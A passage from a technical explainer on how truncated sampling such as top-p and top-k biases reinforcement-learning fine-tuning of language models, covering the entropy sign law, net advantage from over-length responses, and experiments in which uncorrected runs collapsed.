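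A negative estimate turns the penalty into a bonus. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that a model may find it much easier to exploit this than to learn the task, and recommends turning off top-k and top-p when generating text for PPO training. Top-p does limit the bonus, because the average estimate at a prefix can't fall below $\log\pi(S)$, which is at least −0.051 nats at $p=0.95$. Over 1,000 tokens, this could still add up to −51 nats.

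### Earlier results on off-policy baselines

The link between baselines and the sampling distribution is older than its use in language models. Le Roux (2016), in *Efficient iterative policy optimization*, came across it in online advertising, where a company could release a new bidding policy only every few hours or days and each release gathered about a billion samples. The method made the most of each batch by maximising a lower bound on the average reward, and the bound required that no return be negative. If a single outcome had a return of −β, one had to add β to all of them. This didn't change which policy was best, but it added the following term to the bound:

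$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})$$

One bad outcome could therefore hold the whole policy close to its predecessor and slow down learning.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) brought the result to language models in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. They write the loss that uncorrected REINFORCE minimises as a sum of four terms: a constant, a term that pulls the policy towards responses with positive rewards, a term that pushes it away from responses with negative rewards, and $-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, where $c$ is the baseline. A negative baseline pulls the policy towards the sampler, as a positive mean advantage does in the drift, and a positive baseline pushes it away, as a negative mean advantage does.

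Raising the probability of positively rewarded responses has a natural end point, where the policy matches its target. Lowering the probability of negatively rewarded responses has no such end point, because the loss can fall without limit as that probability approaches zero. In experiments on Llama 3 8B, uncorrected REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 at first improved accuracy on grade-school math problems, then collapsed as the policy moved away from its fixed training data. By the end, most of the model's responses lacked a readable answer.

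A push away from the sampler isn't always harmful, though. The same paper proposes a method that reduces the weight of a negatively rewarded response as the policy makes it less likely. With this method, accuracy was highest when the baseline gave correct responses about 10–20% of the total weight. If half the responses in a dataset are correct, that means a baseline of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, which pushes the policy considerably away from the sampler.

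Cao and colleagues ask when the best possible policy would at least stay where it is under an off-policy update. They consider data from a fixed sampler and find only two ways to achieve this:

- Weight each sampled response by the product of its tokens' importance ratios, up to a constant. Responses whose reward equals the baseline are exempt.
- Add a KL penalty towards a reference model, and use the best achievable penalised reward as the baseline.

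GRPO without importance ratios or a KL penalty meets neither condition, so training on such data will generally move the policy away from the optimum, even if it starts there.

Cao and colleagues also analyse AsymRE, a method from Meta that sets the baseline a fixed amount δ below the group mean. This shift adds δ times a supervised fine-tuning update on the sampler's text. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise interprets the added term as imitation of an older version of the policy. Cao and colleagues regard the shift as pessimism, since it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover and away from untested ones that may only seem good. With a KL penalty and an unshifted group mean, their performance guarantee requires the data to cover every policy considered, which truncated data can't do if any of those policies can produce a discarded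 token. With the shift, the data need only cover the policy used for comparison.

In these analyses, the sampler is a fixed source of data or an older copy of the policy, so the pull towards it keeps the policy close to a known distribution. Marek and Ryabinin point out that the sampler also changes in online training, because the engine receives the new weights after each update. In the five-token example with a constant advantage of 1, a single step of size one raises the kept mass from 0.920 to 0.925. It also raises the truncated sampler's probability of A from 0.543 to 0.549, because A is the most likely kept token and gains the most. The next update then pulls the policy towards a distribution that favours A more than before.

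## When does the bias sharpen the policy, and when does it flatten it?

Under top-p, top-k or min-p, drift sharpens the policy when the mean advantage is positive and flattens it when the mean advantage is negative. A sampler that spreads probability more evenly than the policy, such as one with a temperature above one, reverses both effects. Wang and colleagues prove this for a single prefix, then identify which property of a batch determines the direction in group-based training.

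### How one token changes the entropy

The entropy $H = -\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$ is 1.217 nats in the five-token example. It would be 1.609 if all five tokens were equally likely, and zero if one of them were certain. To see how an update changes it, we need its derivative with respect to each logit. Raising $z_v$ changes every probability, since $\partial \pi_w/\partial z_v = \pi_w(\mathbf{1}[w=v] - \pi_v)$, and the chain rule gives

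$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\pi_v(\log \pi_v + 1) + \pi_v(1 - H) = -u_v, \qquad u_v = \pi_v(\log \pi_v + H)$$

The quantity $u_v$ is positive for tokens with probability above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.296 here, and negative for tokens below it.

A policy-gradient step moves all the logits at once. If the sampler draws token $a$, the advantage is $c$ and the step size is $\eta$, the logit of $a$ changes by $\eta c(1-\pi_a)$ and every other logit by $-\eta c\,\pi_v$. Multiplying these changes by the derivatives and adding them up gives

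$$\Delta H = -\eta c\,\Phi(a) + O(\eta^2), \qquad \Phi(a) = u_a - \sum_v \pi_v u_v$$

The last column of the table is $-\Phi$, the entropy change per unit of step size when a draw of the token has an advantage of 1.

| Token | Policy π | u | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | +0.262 | −0.149 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.004 | +0.109 |
| C | 0.12 | −0.108 | +0.221 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.089 | +0.202 |
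| E | 0.03 | −0.069 | +0.181 |

Only reinforcing A lowers the entropy. B is also above the threshold of 0.296, but reinforcing B lowers A's logit by 0.50, which flattens the distribution more than B's own rise sharpens it.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derive the same formula and point out an asymmetry. Reinforcing a token below the threshold always raises entropy, and only tokens above it can lower entropy. Since sampling picks probable tokens more often, they argue that entropy is easier to lower than to raise. With a constant advantage and exact sampling, however, the increases and decreases cancel on average. A is drawn half the time and lowers entropy by 0.149 each time, while the other four tokens make up the other half of the draws and raise it by 0.149 on average. Under exact sampling, entropy therefore changes on average only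 if advantages differ between tokens. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the change depends on the correlation between advantages and log-probabilities, so entropy falls when the tokens with the highest advantages are already the likely ones.

### The sharpness gap

Truncation upsets this balance. It removes D and E, which would have raised the entropy, and draws A more often. Wang and colleagues call the resulting average of $\Phi$ under the sampler the sharpness gap:

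$$\delta(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\Phi] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[u] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[u], \qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[\Delta H] = -\eta c\,\delta(\mu) + O(\eta^2)$$

For a truncated sampler, the gap equals the discarded probability mass times the difference between the probability-weighted means of $u$ over the kept and discarded tokens. In the example, these means are 0.130 and −0.081, so the gap is 0.08 × 0.211, or about 0.017.

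The formula is accurate even for a fairly large step. If we apply the expected update from the previous section, $\mu - \pi$, with a step size of one, the entropy falls from 1.217 to 1.200 nats. With an advantage of −1, it rises to 1.234. Both changes are close to the predicted 0.017.

### The sign law

The sign of the gap depends on how the sampler reweights the policy's tokens. Wang and colleagues define a sampler as sharper than the policy if, whenever one token is more probable than another under the policy, its ratio $\mu_v/\pi_v$ is at least as large. A flatter sampler satisfies the reverse inequality. Top-p, top-k and min-p are all sharper, because the ratio is $1/\pi(S)$ for the set $S$ of most probable tokens that they keep and zero for the rest. Sampling at a temperature below one is also sharper, because the ratio is proportional to $\pi_v^{1/T-1}$, which grows with $\pi_v$. Sampling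 at a temperature above one is flatter, and so is mixing the policy with a uniform distribution.

Their theorem, the sign law, applies to any non-uniform policy that gives every token some probability. It says that $\delta > 0$ if the sampler is sharper than the policy and $\delta < 0$ if it is flatter. Under top-p, to first order and on average, a constant positive advantage therefore lowers the policy's entropy and a constant negative advantage raises it.

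Here are the gaps for several samplers in the five-token example:

| Sampler | Compared with the policy | Sharpness gap | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | Sharper | +0.017 | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| T = 0.5 | Sharper | +0.066 | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Exact sampling | Identical | 0 | No effect | No effect |
| T = 2 | Flatter | −0.054 | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |
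| T = 1.2, then top-k 3 | Neither | +0.006 | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| T = 2, then top-k 3 | Neither | −0.019 | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The theorem doesn't cover the last two rows. A temperature above one followed by truncation raises the relative weight of moderately unlikely tokens and removes the least likely ones, so the sign depends on which effect is larger.

The proof starts with truncation. It compares the kept set $S$ with the set $U$ of tokens for which $u \ge 0$, meaning their probability is at least $e^{-H}$. Both sets run from the most probable token down to some cut-off, so one must contain the other.

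- If $S$ contains $U$, as in the example (where $U$ is A and B), every discarded token has a negative $u$. The policy's overall average of $u$ is never negative, so the kept tokens must have a positive average.
- If $U$ contains $S$, we use the fact that $u$ increases with probability above the threshold. Every kept token then has a $u$ at least as large as every discarded token's, and the least probable token, which truncation always discards, has a negative $u$.

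In both cases the kept tokens have the higher average, so the gap is positive.

Every other sharper sampler can be written as a random mixture of truncations. For example, sampling at $T = 0.5$ gives the same probabilities as picking a top-k limit of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of about 28%, 40%, 18%, 5% and 8%, and then sampling under that limit. The gap is linear in the sampler's probabilities, so the mixture's gap is the average of the truncations' gaps. None of those is negative, so the average isn't either. A flatter sampler is likewise a mixture of samplers that keep only the least probable tokens, and these have negative gaps. Wang and colleagues also tested the theorem numerically on 14,400 random distributions and 4,920 built to be difficult, and found no violation beyond rounding error.

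A year earlier, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, had observed the reversal in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on batches of 4,096 responses and added 64 more per update, sampled at a different temperature and restricted to either correct or incorrect answers. At high temperature, the correct responses raised the policy's entropy and the incorrect ones lowered it. At low temperature, both effects reversed. All four results match the sign law, but they aren't a pure test of a constant shift, because the added responses also carry information about which tokens earn reward.

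### Why group advantages do not cancel

If the loss weights all tokens equally, a group's advantages generally have a constant shift, because they sum to zero over the group's responses but not over its tokens.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses such a token-level loss because the original GRPO loss penalised each token too little in very long responses, which often contained gibberish and repetition. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a side effect they call sign-length coupling. A token-level loss weights positive advantages in proportion to the average length of the correct responses, and negative advantages in proportion to the average length of the incorrect ones. If the incorrect responses are longer on average, the negative advantages get more weight.

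Wang and colleagues measure this imbalance by the net advantage, the mean advantage of a group with each response weighted by its tokens' weight in the loss:

$$N = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i L_i A_i}{\sum_i \omega_i L_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of response $i$, $A_i$ its advantage and $\omega_i$ the weight of each of its tokens. If all tokens have the same weight and the baseline is the group's mean reward $\bar r$, this becomes

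$$N = \frac{\sum_i L_i (r_i - \bar r)}{\sum_i L_i} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, L)}{\bar L}$$

because the numerator, divided by the number of responses, is the average of $rL$ minus the product of the average reward and the average length $\bar L$. So the sign of the net advantage depends only on whether longer responses tend to earn more or less.

Take a group of four responses with a limit of 2,000 tokens. The last one reaches the limit without giving an answer.

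| Response | Length | Reward | Advantage | Length × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | +0.5 | +250 |
| 2 | 700 | 1 | +0.5 | +350 |
| 3 | 800 | 0 | −0.5 | −400 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0 | −0.5 | −1,000 |

The advantages sum to zero, but the last column sums to −800. Dividing by the total of 4,000 tokens gives a net advantage of −0.20. The covariance formula gives the same result, since the average of $rL$ is 300, the product of the averages is 500, and −200/1,000 = −0.20. Under top-p, a shift of this sign raises entropy.

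### Masking or failing over-length responses

Response 4 alone contributes −1,000 to the sum, so the result depends heavily on how the training system treats responses that hit the length limit. By default, the DAPO team gave such responses a punitive reward, but they worried that this could penalise sound reasoning merely for being long. They found that masking these responses, or leaving them out of the loss, made training more stable.

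If we mask response 4 but still count its zero reward in the baseline, the first three advantages stay the same. Their lengths times their advantages now sum to +200 over 2,000 tokens, and the net advantage is +0.10. The masked response has lowered the baseline for everyone else without contributing a negative advantage of its own. In general,

$$N_{\text{mask}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_M(r, L)}{\bar L_M} + \frac{n_{\text{mask}}}{G}\,\bar r_M$$

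where $M$ is the set of unmasked responses, $n_{\text{mask}}$ is the number of masked ones and $G$ is the group size. In the example, the two terms are −0.067 and +0.167. The second term is never negative if rewards are zero or one, but the first can outweigh it, so masking doesn't guarantee a positive net advantage.

| Treatment of response 4 | Equal weight per token | Equal weight per response |
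|---|---|---|
| Counted as a failure | −0.20 | 0 |
| Masked, but counted in the baseline | +0.10 | +0.167 |
| Dropped before computing the baseline | −0.067 | 0 |

Two seemingly minor choices can thus determine whether truncation raises or lowers the entropy. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, counting over-length responses as failures did raise the entropy, and masking them lowered it. Some systems also reduce the reward for completed responses that come close to the length limit, which shifts the covariance further in the negative direction.

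Marking over-length responses as failures doesn't always produce a negative net advantage either. Han and Hu state that longer responses tend to earn higher rewards in practice. If this holds for a task and few responses reach the limit, the covariance would be positive and truncation would sharpen the policy, even with over-length responses marked as failures.

Weighting all responses equally makes the net advantage zero when nothing is masked. *SCOPE-RL* also reports an experiment that changed the sampling temperature for the whole batch, instead of adding only correct or only incorrect responses. Entropy fell steadily at every temperature. Equal weighting may have been the reason, since the opposite effects of positive and negative advantages would have largely cancelled in the GRPO loss used there.

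### The covariance between advantage and gap

A net advantage of zero removes the drift's effect on entropy only if the sharpness gap is unrelated to the advantages. Write $\bar\delta_i$ for the mean gap over the prefixes of response $i$, $\bar\delta_g$ for its weighted mean over group $g$, and $W_g$ for the group's total token weight. Wang and colleagues show that the first-order entropy change, added up over the prefixes in the batch, is

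$$\Delta H_{\text{total}} = -\eta \sum_g W_g \big[\, N_g\,\bar\delta_g + \mathrm{Cov}_g(A, \bar\delta) \,\big] + \text{on-policy term}$$

The on-policy term contains the correlation between advantages and log-probabilities that changes entropy under exact sampling. The bracket contains the effect of the drift and is zero if the sampler and the policy are the same. A response can add a lot of drift by being long, which affects the net advantage, or by having a large gap at each prefix, which affects the gap covariance. Changing the baseline affects only the net-advantage part.

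The paper isolates the gap covariance with a two-token example. The first token chooses between two branches with equal probability, and only responses on one branch earn a reward. Every response has the same length, so the net advantage is zero. The second token has two options, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the rewarded branch and 0.99 and 0.01 on the other. The sampler always picks the more likely one.

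The sharpness gap is 0.089 on the rewarded branch and 0.0009 on the other branch. The positive advantage therefore lowers the entropy of the rewarded branch by much more than the negative advantage raises the entropy of the other. With groups of eight, the expected total change in entropy is $-0.0096\,\eta$. Swapping the rewards would make this change positive. In the previous section's example with first tokens X and Y, the same distribution followed both tokens, so the gaps were equal and the two entropy changes cancelled.

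Real responses seem to resemble the swapped version. In a 9-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues examined, the mean gap was 0.0055 on completed but incorrect responses and 0.0040 on correct ones, because failed responses pass through prefixes where the model is less confident. The larger gaps therefore receive negative advantages, which raises the entropy. On three training batches from this model, the net advantage accounted for 66–78% of the drift's entropy effect when over-length responses counted as failures, and the gap covariance accounted for the rest. With masking, the gap covariance offset 9–16% of the net advantage's effect. These figures come from one model and one sampler, and the theory doesn't determine the sign of the covariance.

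### Why a push accelerates and a pull slows down

In the feedback loop from the previous section, the policy moves towards the sampler, and the sampler then becomes sharper too. Wang and colleagues study how the size of the drift changes during such a loop, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, a prefix has $k$ equally likely head tokens and a much larger number of equally likely tail tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the head and discards the tail, whose total probability is $x$. The vocabulary size is $V$, and every response has the same advantage $c$.

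Each expected update raises the head logits by $\eta c\,x/k$ and lowers the tail logits by $\eta c\,x/(V-k)$. The distance between them therefore changes at a rate of $\eta c \kappa x$, where $\kappa = 1/k + 1/(V-k)$. The discarded mass responds to this distance at a rate of $-x(1-x)$, and multiplying the two rates gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\eta c \kappa\, x^2 (1 - x)$$

The rate at which the discarded mass $x$ changes thus depends on $x$ itself. When $c$ is negative, each update pushes the policy away from the sampler and increases $x$, which makes the next update larger until $x$ reaches two thirds. When $c$ is positive, each update pulls the policy towards the sampler and reduces $x$, which makes the next update smaller, so $x$ decays only in proportion to $1/t$.

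Suppose the vocabulary has 151,000 tokens, $k$ is 20 and the discarded mass starts at 3%. A push doubles the discarded mass to 6% in $17.4/(\eta|c|\kappa)$ steps, then raises it from 6% to 50% in about the same number of steps. Over that total number of steps, a pull of the same strength lowers the discarded mass from 3% to only 1.5%.

Learning from rewards often sharpens the policy as well, and this can hold back a push. If it widens the distance between head and tail logits at a constant rate $\rho$, there is a threshold at

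$$x^* = \frac{\rho}{\eta |c| \kappa}$$

Below the threshold, learning outweighs the bias's flattening effect and the discarded mass shrinks, while above it the flattening effect is stronger and the policy keeps getting flatter. Two runs with the same reward and training rule could therefore end up in opposite states because one began with a slightly flatter policy.

The asymmetry also explains why a zero net advantage may not be enough. Suppose half the prefixes receive a push and the other half a pull, and their effects on total entropy cancel at first. The push accelerates while the pull fades. With the same vocabulary and $k$, prefixes that start with 3% discarded gain 4.8 nats by the time they reach 50%. Prefixes that start with 2% discarded can lose at most 0.3 nats, because their entropy can't fall below that of 20 equally likely tokens. Total entropy must therefore rise eventually,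 even if it falls at first. Adding a constant smaller than the push to every advantage delays this rise but doesn't prevent it, so Wang and colleagues also derive baselines that adapt as the gaps change. If we weight each prefix's entropy by how often the policy visits that prefix, the pushed prefixes don't raise the average when they are rare enough.

The two-level model leaves out some effects that occur in a real distribution. Its head tokens all stay equally likely, whereas in the five-token example the pull also favours A over B and C. Under top-p, the pull can also strengthen again when C drops out of the nucleus, because the discarded mass then jumps back to 0.10.

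### Top-p limits the drift and top-k does not

The acceleration depends on the discarded mass being able to grow. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, so more probability falls outside them as the policy flattens. Top-p enlarges the nucleus as needed to keep the discarded mass at or below $1-p$. At $p = 0.95$, the previous section's limit of $0.10\,\eta|c|$ on the summed logit changes therefore holds however flat the policy becomes. In the two-level model under top-k, the same sum reaches $1.0\,\eta|c|$ when half the probability is in the tail.

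Combining top-k with top-p doesn't preserve top-p's limit on how much probability is cut. If the engine first keeps the top 20 tokens and then applies top-p 0.95, the second rule uses the renormalised probabilities of those 20 tokens. The top-k cut may already have removed any amount of the policy's probability.

The limit applies only to each step, so a push of constant size can still flatten the policy over many updates, although it doesn't accelerate as it can with top-k.

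### The assumptions behind the theory

The sign law is a first-order result about expected updates. It assumes small, plain gradient steps and that each prefix has its own logits, so an update at one prefix does not affect the others. The predictions are accurate when these assumptions hold. Wang and colleagues built an artificial task with eight problems and used a table of logits instead of a neural network. With top-p 0.9, the first-order formula predicted the entropy change over 300 gradient steps to within 3%.

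The formula for whole batches also treats the token weights and the baseline as fixed, although both depend on the sampled responses. That dependence can change entropy even under exact sampling. For example, suppose a response ends after its first token with probability 0.8 and otherwise continues with one random token. If the loss divides by the total number of tokens in the group, each token counts for more in groups with many short responses. A constant advantage $c$ then favours the short response, and with groups of eight the entropy changes by $-0.0060\,\eta c$ on average. This effect shrinks in inverse proportion to the group size. Masking similarly favours responses that finish, because whether the system masks a response depends on its tokens, but larger groups don't remove that effect.

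In a neural network, all prefixes share the same parameters, so an update at one prefix can change the entropy at another. Most training also uses Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can reverse the sign of the effect at individual prefixes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the related theory for exact sampling and found only weak correlations between the predicted covariances and the measured entropy changes, which it tentatively attributes to the theory's assumption of plain gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that their token-level formula closely tracked measured changes in entropy during training. To test the drift itself, Wang and colleagues applied the same positive shift to every advantage in a batch from the 9-billion-parameter model. Under truncated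 sampling, this lowered entropy on held-out prompts both with plain gradient steps and with Adam's rescaling.

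## What happens to training runs that leave the mismatch uncorrected?

The results of uncorrected runs have ranged from total collapse to a shift in entropy with no visible effect on accuracy. The worst results came from runs that counted over-length responses as failures, combined top-p with a top-k limit, and lasted long enough for the drift to become self-reinforcing.

### Divergence in a trillion-parameter model

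Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes the fastest failure on record, which also involved the largest model, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active per token. The team sampled rollouts with top-p 0.97 and found that training could diverge "within a few training steps" if the learner kept backpropagating through the logits of tokens outside the nucleus. The team then changed the learner to exclude those tokens.

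This observation comes from practice, not a controlled experiment. Microsoft AI gives no training curve, number of runs or comparison with exact sampling, so it's unclear how often the divergence happened or what form it took. The system also had other sources of mismatch, since it took five gradient steps between updates of the inference engine and accepted rollouts from a policy up to 40 gradient steps old. Early in development, small numerical differences between the engine and the learner sometimes made runs diverge too. Truncation may lead to divergence faster in a system like this than in one where it is the only source of mismatch.

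### Fifteen steps on a 2B model

Wang and colleagues ran the controlled comparisons, mostly by training Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics problems. Each step used 16 groups of 8 responses of up to 2,048 tokens each, a group-mean baseline, equal weight for every token in a group and one Adam update. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. To track entropy, they generated one response to each of 64 held-out prompts with the starting model. Before every update, they measured the policy's full-softmax entropy at each token of these fixed responses. The entropy started at 0.30 nats.

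In one experiment, two copies of the model were trained for five steps on the same prompts, one with every advantage set to +1 and the other with every advantage set to −1. Giving every response the same advantage should teach the model nothing. Under exact sampling, neither copy's entropy changed by more than 0.002 nats. With top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95, entropy fell by about 0.07 nats in the +1 copy and rose by about 0.09 nats in the −1 copy.

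With real rewards, the direction depended on how over-length responses, about 30% of the total, were handled. Masking them gave a net advantage of about +0.30, and counting them as failures gave about −0.08. The table shows the average change in entropy per step, in thousandths of a nat. The learner used temperature one and the full vocabulary throughout.

| Sampler | Seeds | Over-length responses masked | Over-length responses failed |
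|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | 3 | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| Exact sampling | 3 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 2 | −13.5 | +20.3 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 3 | +21.5 | −11.6 |

All three mismatched samplers moved entropy in the direction the sign law predicts, including the reversal at temperature 1.2. Under exact sampling, masking and failing gave almost the same result. Under truncation, failing raised entropy by about 0.18 nats over 15 steps, an increase of more than half its starting value. Accuracy on the training batches had not yet changed in response, and stayed between 56% and 59% under truncation with either rule.

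Another experiment varied only the net advantage. Wang and colleagues started from the rule that fails over-length responses and added a constant to the advantages in each group, which moved the net advantage through seven values from −0.157 to +0.066. Over 21 runs, the entropy slope fell linearly from +18.8 to −4.1 thousandths of a nat per step. Raising the net advantage by 0.1 lowered the slope by 10.7 thousandths under truncation, but changed it by 0.1 thousandths under exact sampling, with a standard error of 0.3.

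The line crosses zero at a net advantage of +0.025. At a net advantage of zero, entropy still rose by 2.4 thousandths per step, because the gap covariance remained. The masked runs also lie well off the line, at −9.4 instead of −29. Masking removes the over-length responses, whose gaps are 1.5 times as large as those of completed ones, so each unit of net advantage produces less drift. Adam also weakens the effect of a large drift. Halving the net advantage of the masked runs hardly changed their slope under Adam, but halved it under plain gradient steps.

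The net advantage is thus a good predictor of the entropy slope's direction, but it predicts the slope's size only within a single rule. The full first-order drift, which includes the gap covariance, predicted size better across rules. Its correlation with the entropy slope was 0.97 in 35 runs that used 13 rules under the same truncated sampler.

All of these runs took one optimiser step per batch, while many practical recipes take several. When Wang and colleagues took four clipped steps per batch, scoring over-length responses as failures raised entropy by 124 and 140 thousandths of a nat per batch in two seeds, about eleven times as fast as with one step. Masking those responses lowered entropy only about one and a half times as fast as with one step. This difference fits the theory's asymmetry between a push and a pull. Under exact sampling with four steps, entropy fell by 1 to 5 thousandths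 of a nat per batch in every run.

### From rising entropy to collapse

Over a longer run, the steady rise in entropy accelerated sharply. With top-k 20, top-p 0.95 and over-length responses counted as failures, entropy passed 0.5 nats at step 17 in all three seeds. By step 50 it had reached 4.4 to 5.5 nats, equivalent to an even choice among roughly 85 to 250 tokens. Between those steps it rose more than ten times as fast as in the first 15 steps. The average sharpness gap in the training batches had meanwhile grown from 0.003 to between 0.04 and 0.08, so each update contained much more drift than the early ones.

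Accuracy on 300 held-out problems fell from 45.8% at the start to 28.1% at step 25 and zero at step 50. Wang and colleagues stopped these runs at step 50 and ran several other configurations to 100 steps. In the table, "adjusted" means the baseline weighted each response's reward by its length, which sets the net advantage to zero but does not remove the gap covariance. The accuracies are averages over seeds.

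| Sampler and rule | Seeds | Entropy at end | Accuracy, step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, failed | 3 | 4.4–5.5 (step 50) | 28.1% | 0% | not run |
| Top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, failed, adjusted | 3 | 4.5–6.5 | 55.7% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| Top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, masked | 3 | 0.07 | 64.6% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| Top-p 0.95 alone, failed, adjusted | 2 | 0.7–1.1 | 53.2% | 62.7% | 60.5% |
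| Exact sampling, failed, adjusted | 2 | 0.2–0.3 | 58.4% | 65.7% | 69.7% |

No 100-step control combines exact sampling with the ordinary group-mean baseline. The closest is the last row, which uses exact sampling with the adjusted baseline. It is a reasonable substitute because the two baselines gave almost the same entropy slope under exact sampling in the 15-step runs. Given this control, the collapse is very unlikely to be a side effect of the model, the problems or the learning rate.

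Sharpening did much less harm than flattening. The masked runs lost most of their entropy, but they initially learned faster than the exact-sampling runs and still answered 65% of the problems correctly at step 100. They may have been nearing the limit of what they could learn, since accuracy fell by 8.0 and 4.6 points in two of the three seeds over the last 25 steps. With 300 problems, a single evaluation has a standard error of almost 3 points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of truncation, because the exact-sampling runs used a different rule for over-length responses.

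Wang and colleagues found that a policy that started flatter kept getting flatter only when the sampler truncated. They divided the starting model's logits by 1.2, which raised its entropy from 0.30 to 0.40 nats, and trained it with the adjusted baseline. Under exact sampling, entropy returned to 0.30 within 50 steps, and accuracy reached 64% and 68% in the two seeds. Under truncation, entropy passed 1.0 nats at steps 25 and 28, compared with steps 43 to 46 from the unmodified start.

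### Top-p without top-k

The 2B model runs that collapsed all used both top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. The more limited evidence on top-p alone suggests a real but milder effect.

Twelve short runs of 15 steps each, at p = 0.99 and p = 0.8, show how much the entropy slopes of the masked and failed runs differed. Under exact sampling, the difference was 0.0007 nats per step in the opposite direction.

| Sampler | Failed minus masked (thousandths of a nat per step) |
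|---|---|
| Top-p 0.99 | 5.9 |
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | 21.3 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 36.5 |

Even p = 0.99 still produced 28% of the drift's effect on entropy seen with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. Across these samplers, the average sharpness gap varied by a factor of 23, but the difference in slopes varied only by a factor of six. Raising the threshold is therefore a weak remedy, because it shrinks the gap much more than it shrinks the effect on entropy.

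Only the two 100-step runs in the table above use the common setting of p = 0.95 without top-k. Their entropy rose from 0.30 to peaks of 1.40 and 1.68 nats, at steps 83 and 76, and then fell to 0.72 and 1.08. Their accuracy ended at 64.3% and 56.7%, compared with 71.3% and 68.0% in the two exact-sampling runs. In runs that added top-k 20 but kept the same seeds and training rule, entropy peaked at 4.53 and 6.45 nats, and accuracy ended at 37.3% and 16.0%.

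Training therefore went poorly with top-p alone but failed when top-k was also used. Top-p's cap on the discarded mass helps explain the difference, since the average gap only doubled under top-p alone but grew more than tenfold with top-k. The cap does not explain why entropy later fell, and Wang and colleagues leave that question open.

These two runs may also understate the effect of top-p. Their adjusted baseline removed the net-advantage part of the drift, which is the larger part when over-length responses count as failures. With top-k present, the same adjustment made entropy pass 0.5 nats 17 or 18 steps later. No long run used top-p alone with an ordinary group-mean baseline.

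The 2B results are also hard to reconcile with the divergence at Microsoft AI, where p was 0.97 and less probability mass could be discarded. That run failed within a few steps, far faster than any effect of top-p alone on the 2B model. The most likely explanation is the number of gradient steps per batch, because taking four steps strongly amplified the drift at 2B, but that experiment also used top-k. The age of the rollouts and the routing of tokens to experts could also have contributed.

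### Accuracy at 9B

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy more thoroughly in their experiments on a 9-billion-parameter model, using four seeds per condition and several benchmarks. They started all the new runs from a checkpoint of MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B that had already trained for 20 steps with top-k 20, top-p 0.95 and no correction. Each run then took ten more steps with 32 groups of 8 responses and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Responses over the limit counted as failures, and completed responses longer than 6,000 tokens lost some reward.

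| After ten steps | Truncated, uncorrected | Exact sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy (nats) | +0.215 | +0.007 |
| Held-out problems | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 92.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.9% | 49.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 32.1% | 40.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 71.7% | 84.4% |

The starting checkpoint had solved 78.7% of the held-out problems, so ten uncorrected steps appear to have lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. That estimate is uncertain because the starting value comes from one evaluation with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 8.7-point gap between the two conditions is better supported, and its direction is the same on every benchmark. All evaluations used the truncated sampler, so the sampling method did not put the uncorrected model at a disadvantage.

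The model had already drifted for 20 steps when the runs split, so the exact-sampling runs may have gained some of their 5.3 points by undoing that damage. The experiment therefore compares continuing with the mismatch to stopping it, and the gap could be smaller if the runs started from a fresh model. The running averages stored by the Adam optimiser also came from the uncorrected run, but they do not seem to be the cause. When Wang and colleagues reset them at the split, two uncorrected runs still ended at an average of 76.0% with an entropy rise of 0.206 nats.

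When over-length responses were masked, entropy fell from 0.496 to 0.430 nats in one truncated run and rose slightly, to 0.526, in one exact-sampling run. The change in entropy therefore seems to depend on how over-length responses are treated at this size too, though the evidence comes from a single seed.

### A weaker response and an independent comparison

The effect was much smaller in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which is from a different model family. Under top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, the slopes of the masked and failed runs differed by 2.7 and 2.9 thousandths of a nat per step in two seeds, about an eighth of the 21.3 found for Qwen3.5-2B. The difference had the same sign and again vanished under exact sampling. Over 15 steps, entropy moved by 0.01 to 0.03 nats, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for Qwen3.5-2B.

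This is surprising because the sharpness gap and the first-order drift were about as large for OLMo as for Qwen. Wang and colleagues conclude that how much a given drift changes entropy depends on the model. A team that measures a sharpness gap of 0.003 in its own logs therefore knows in which direction the drift pushes entropy, but can't predict from Qwen's results how soon this would become a problem.

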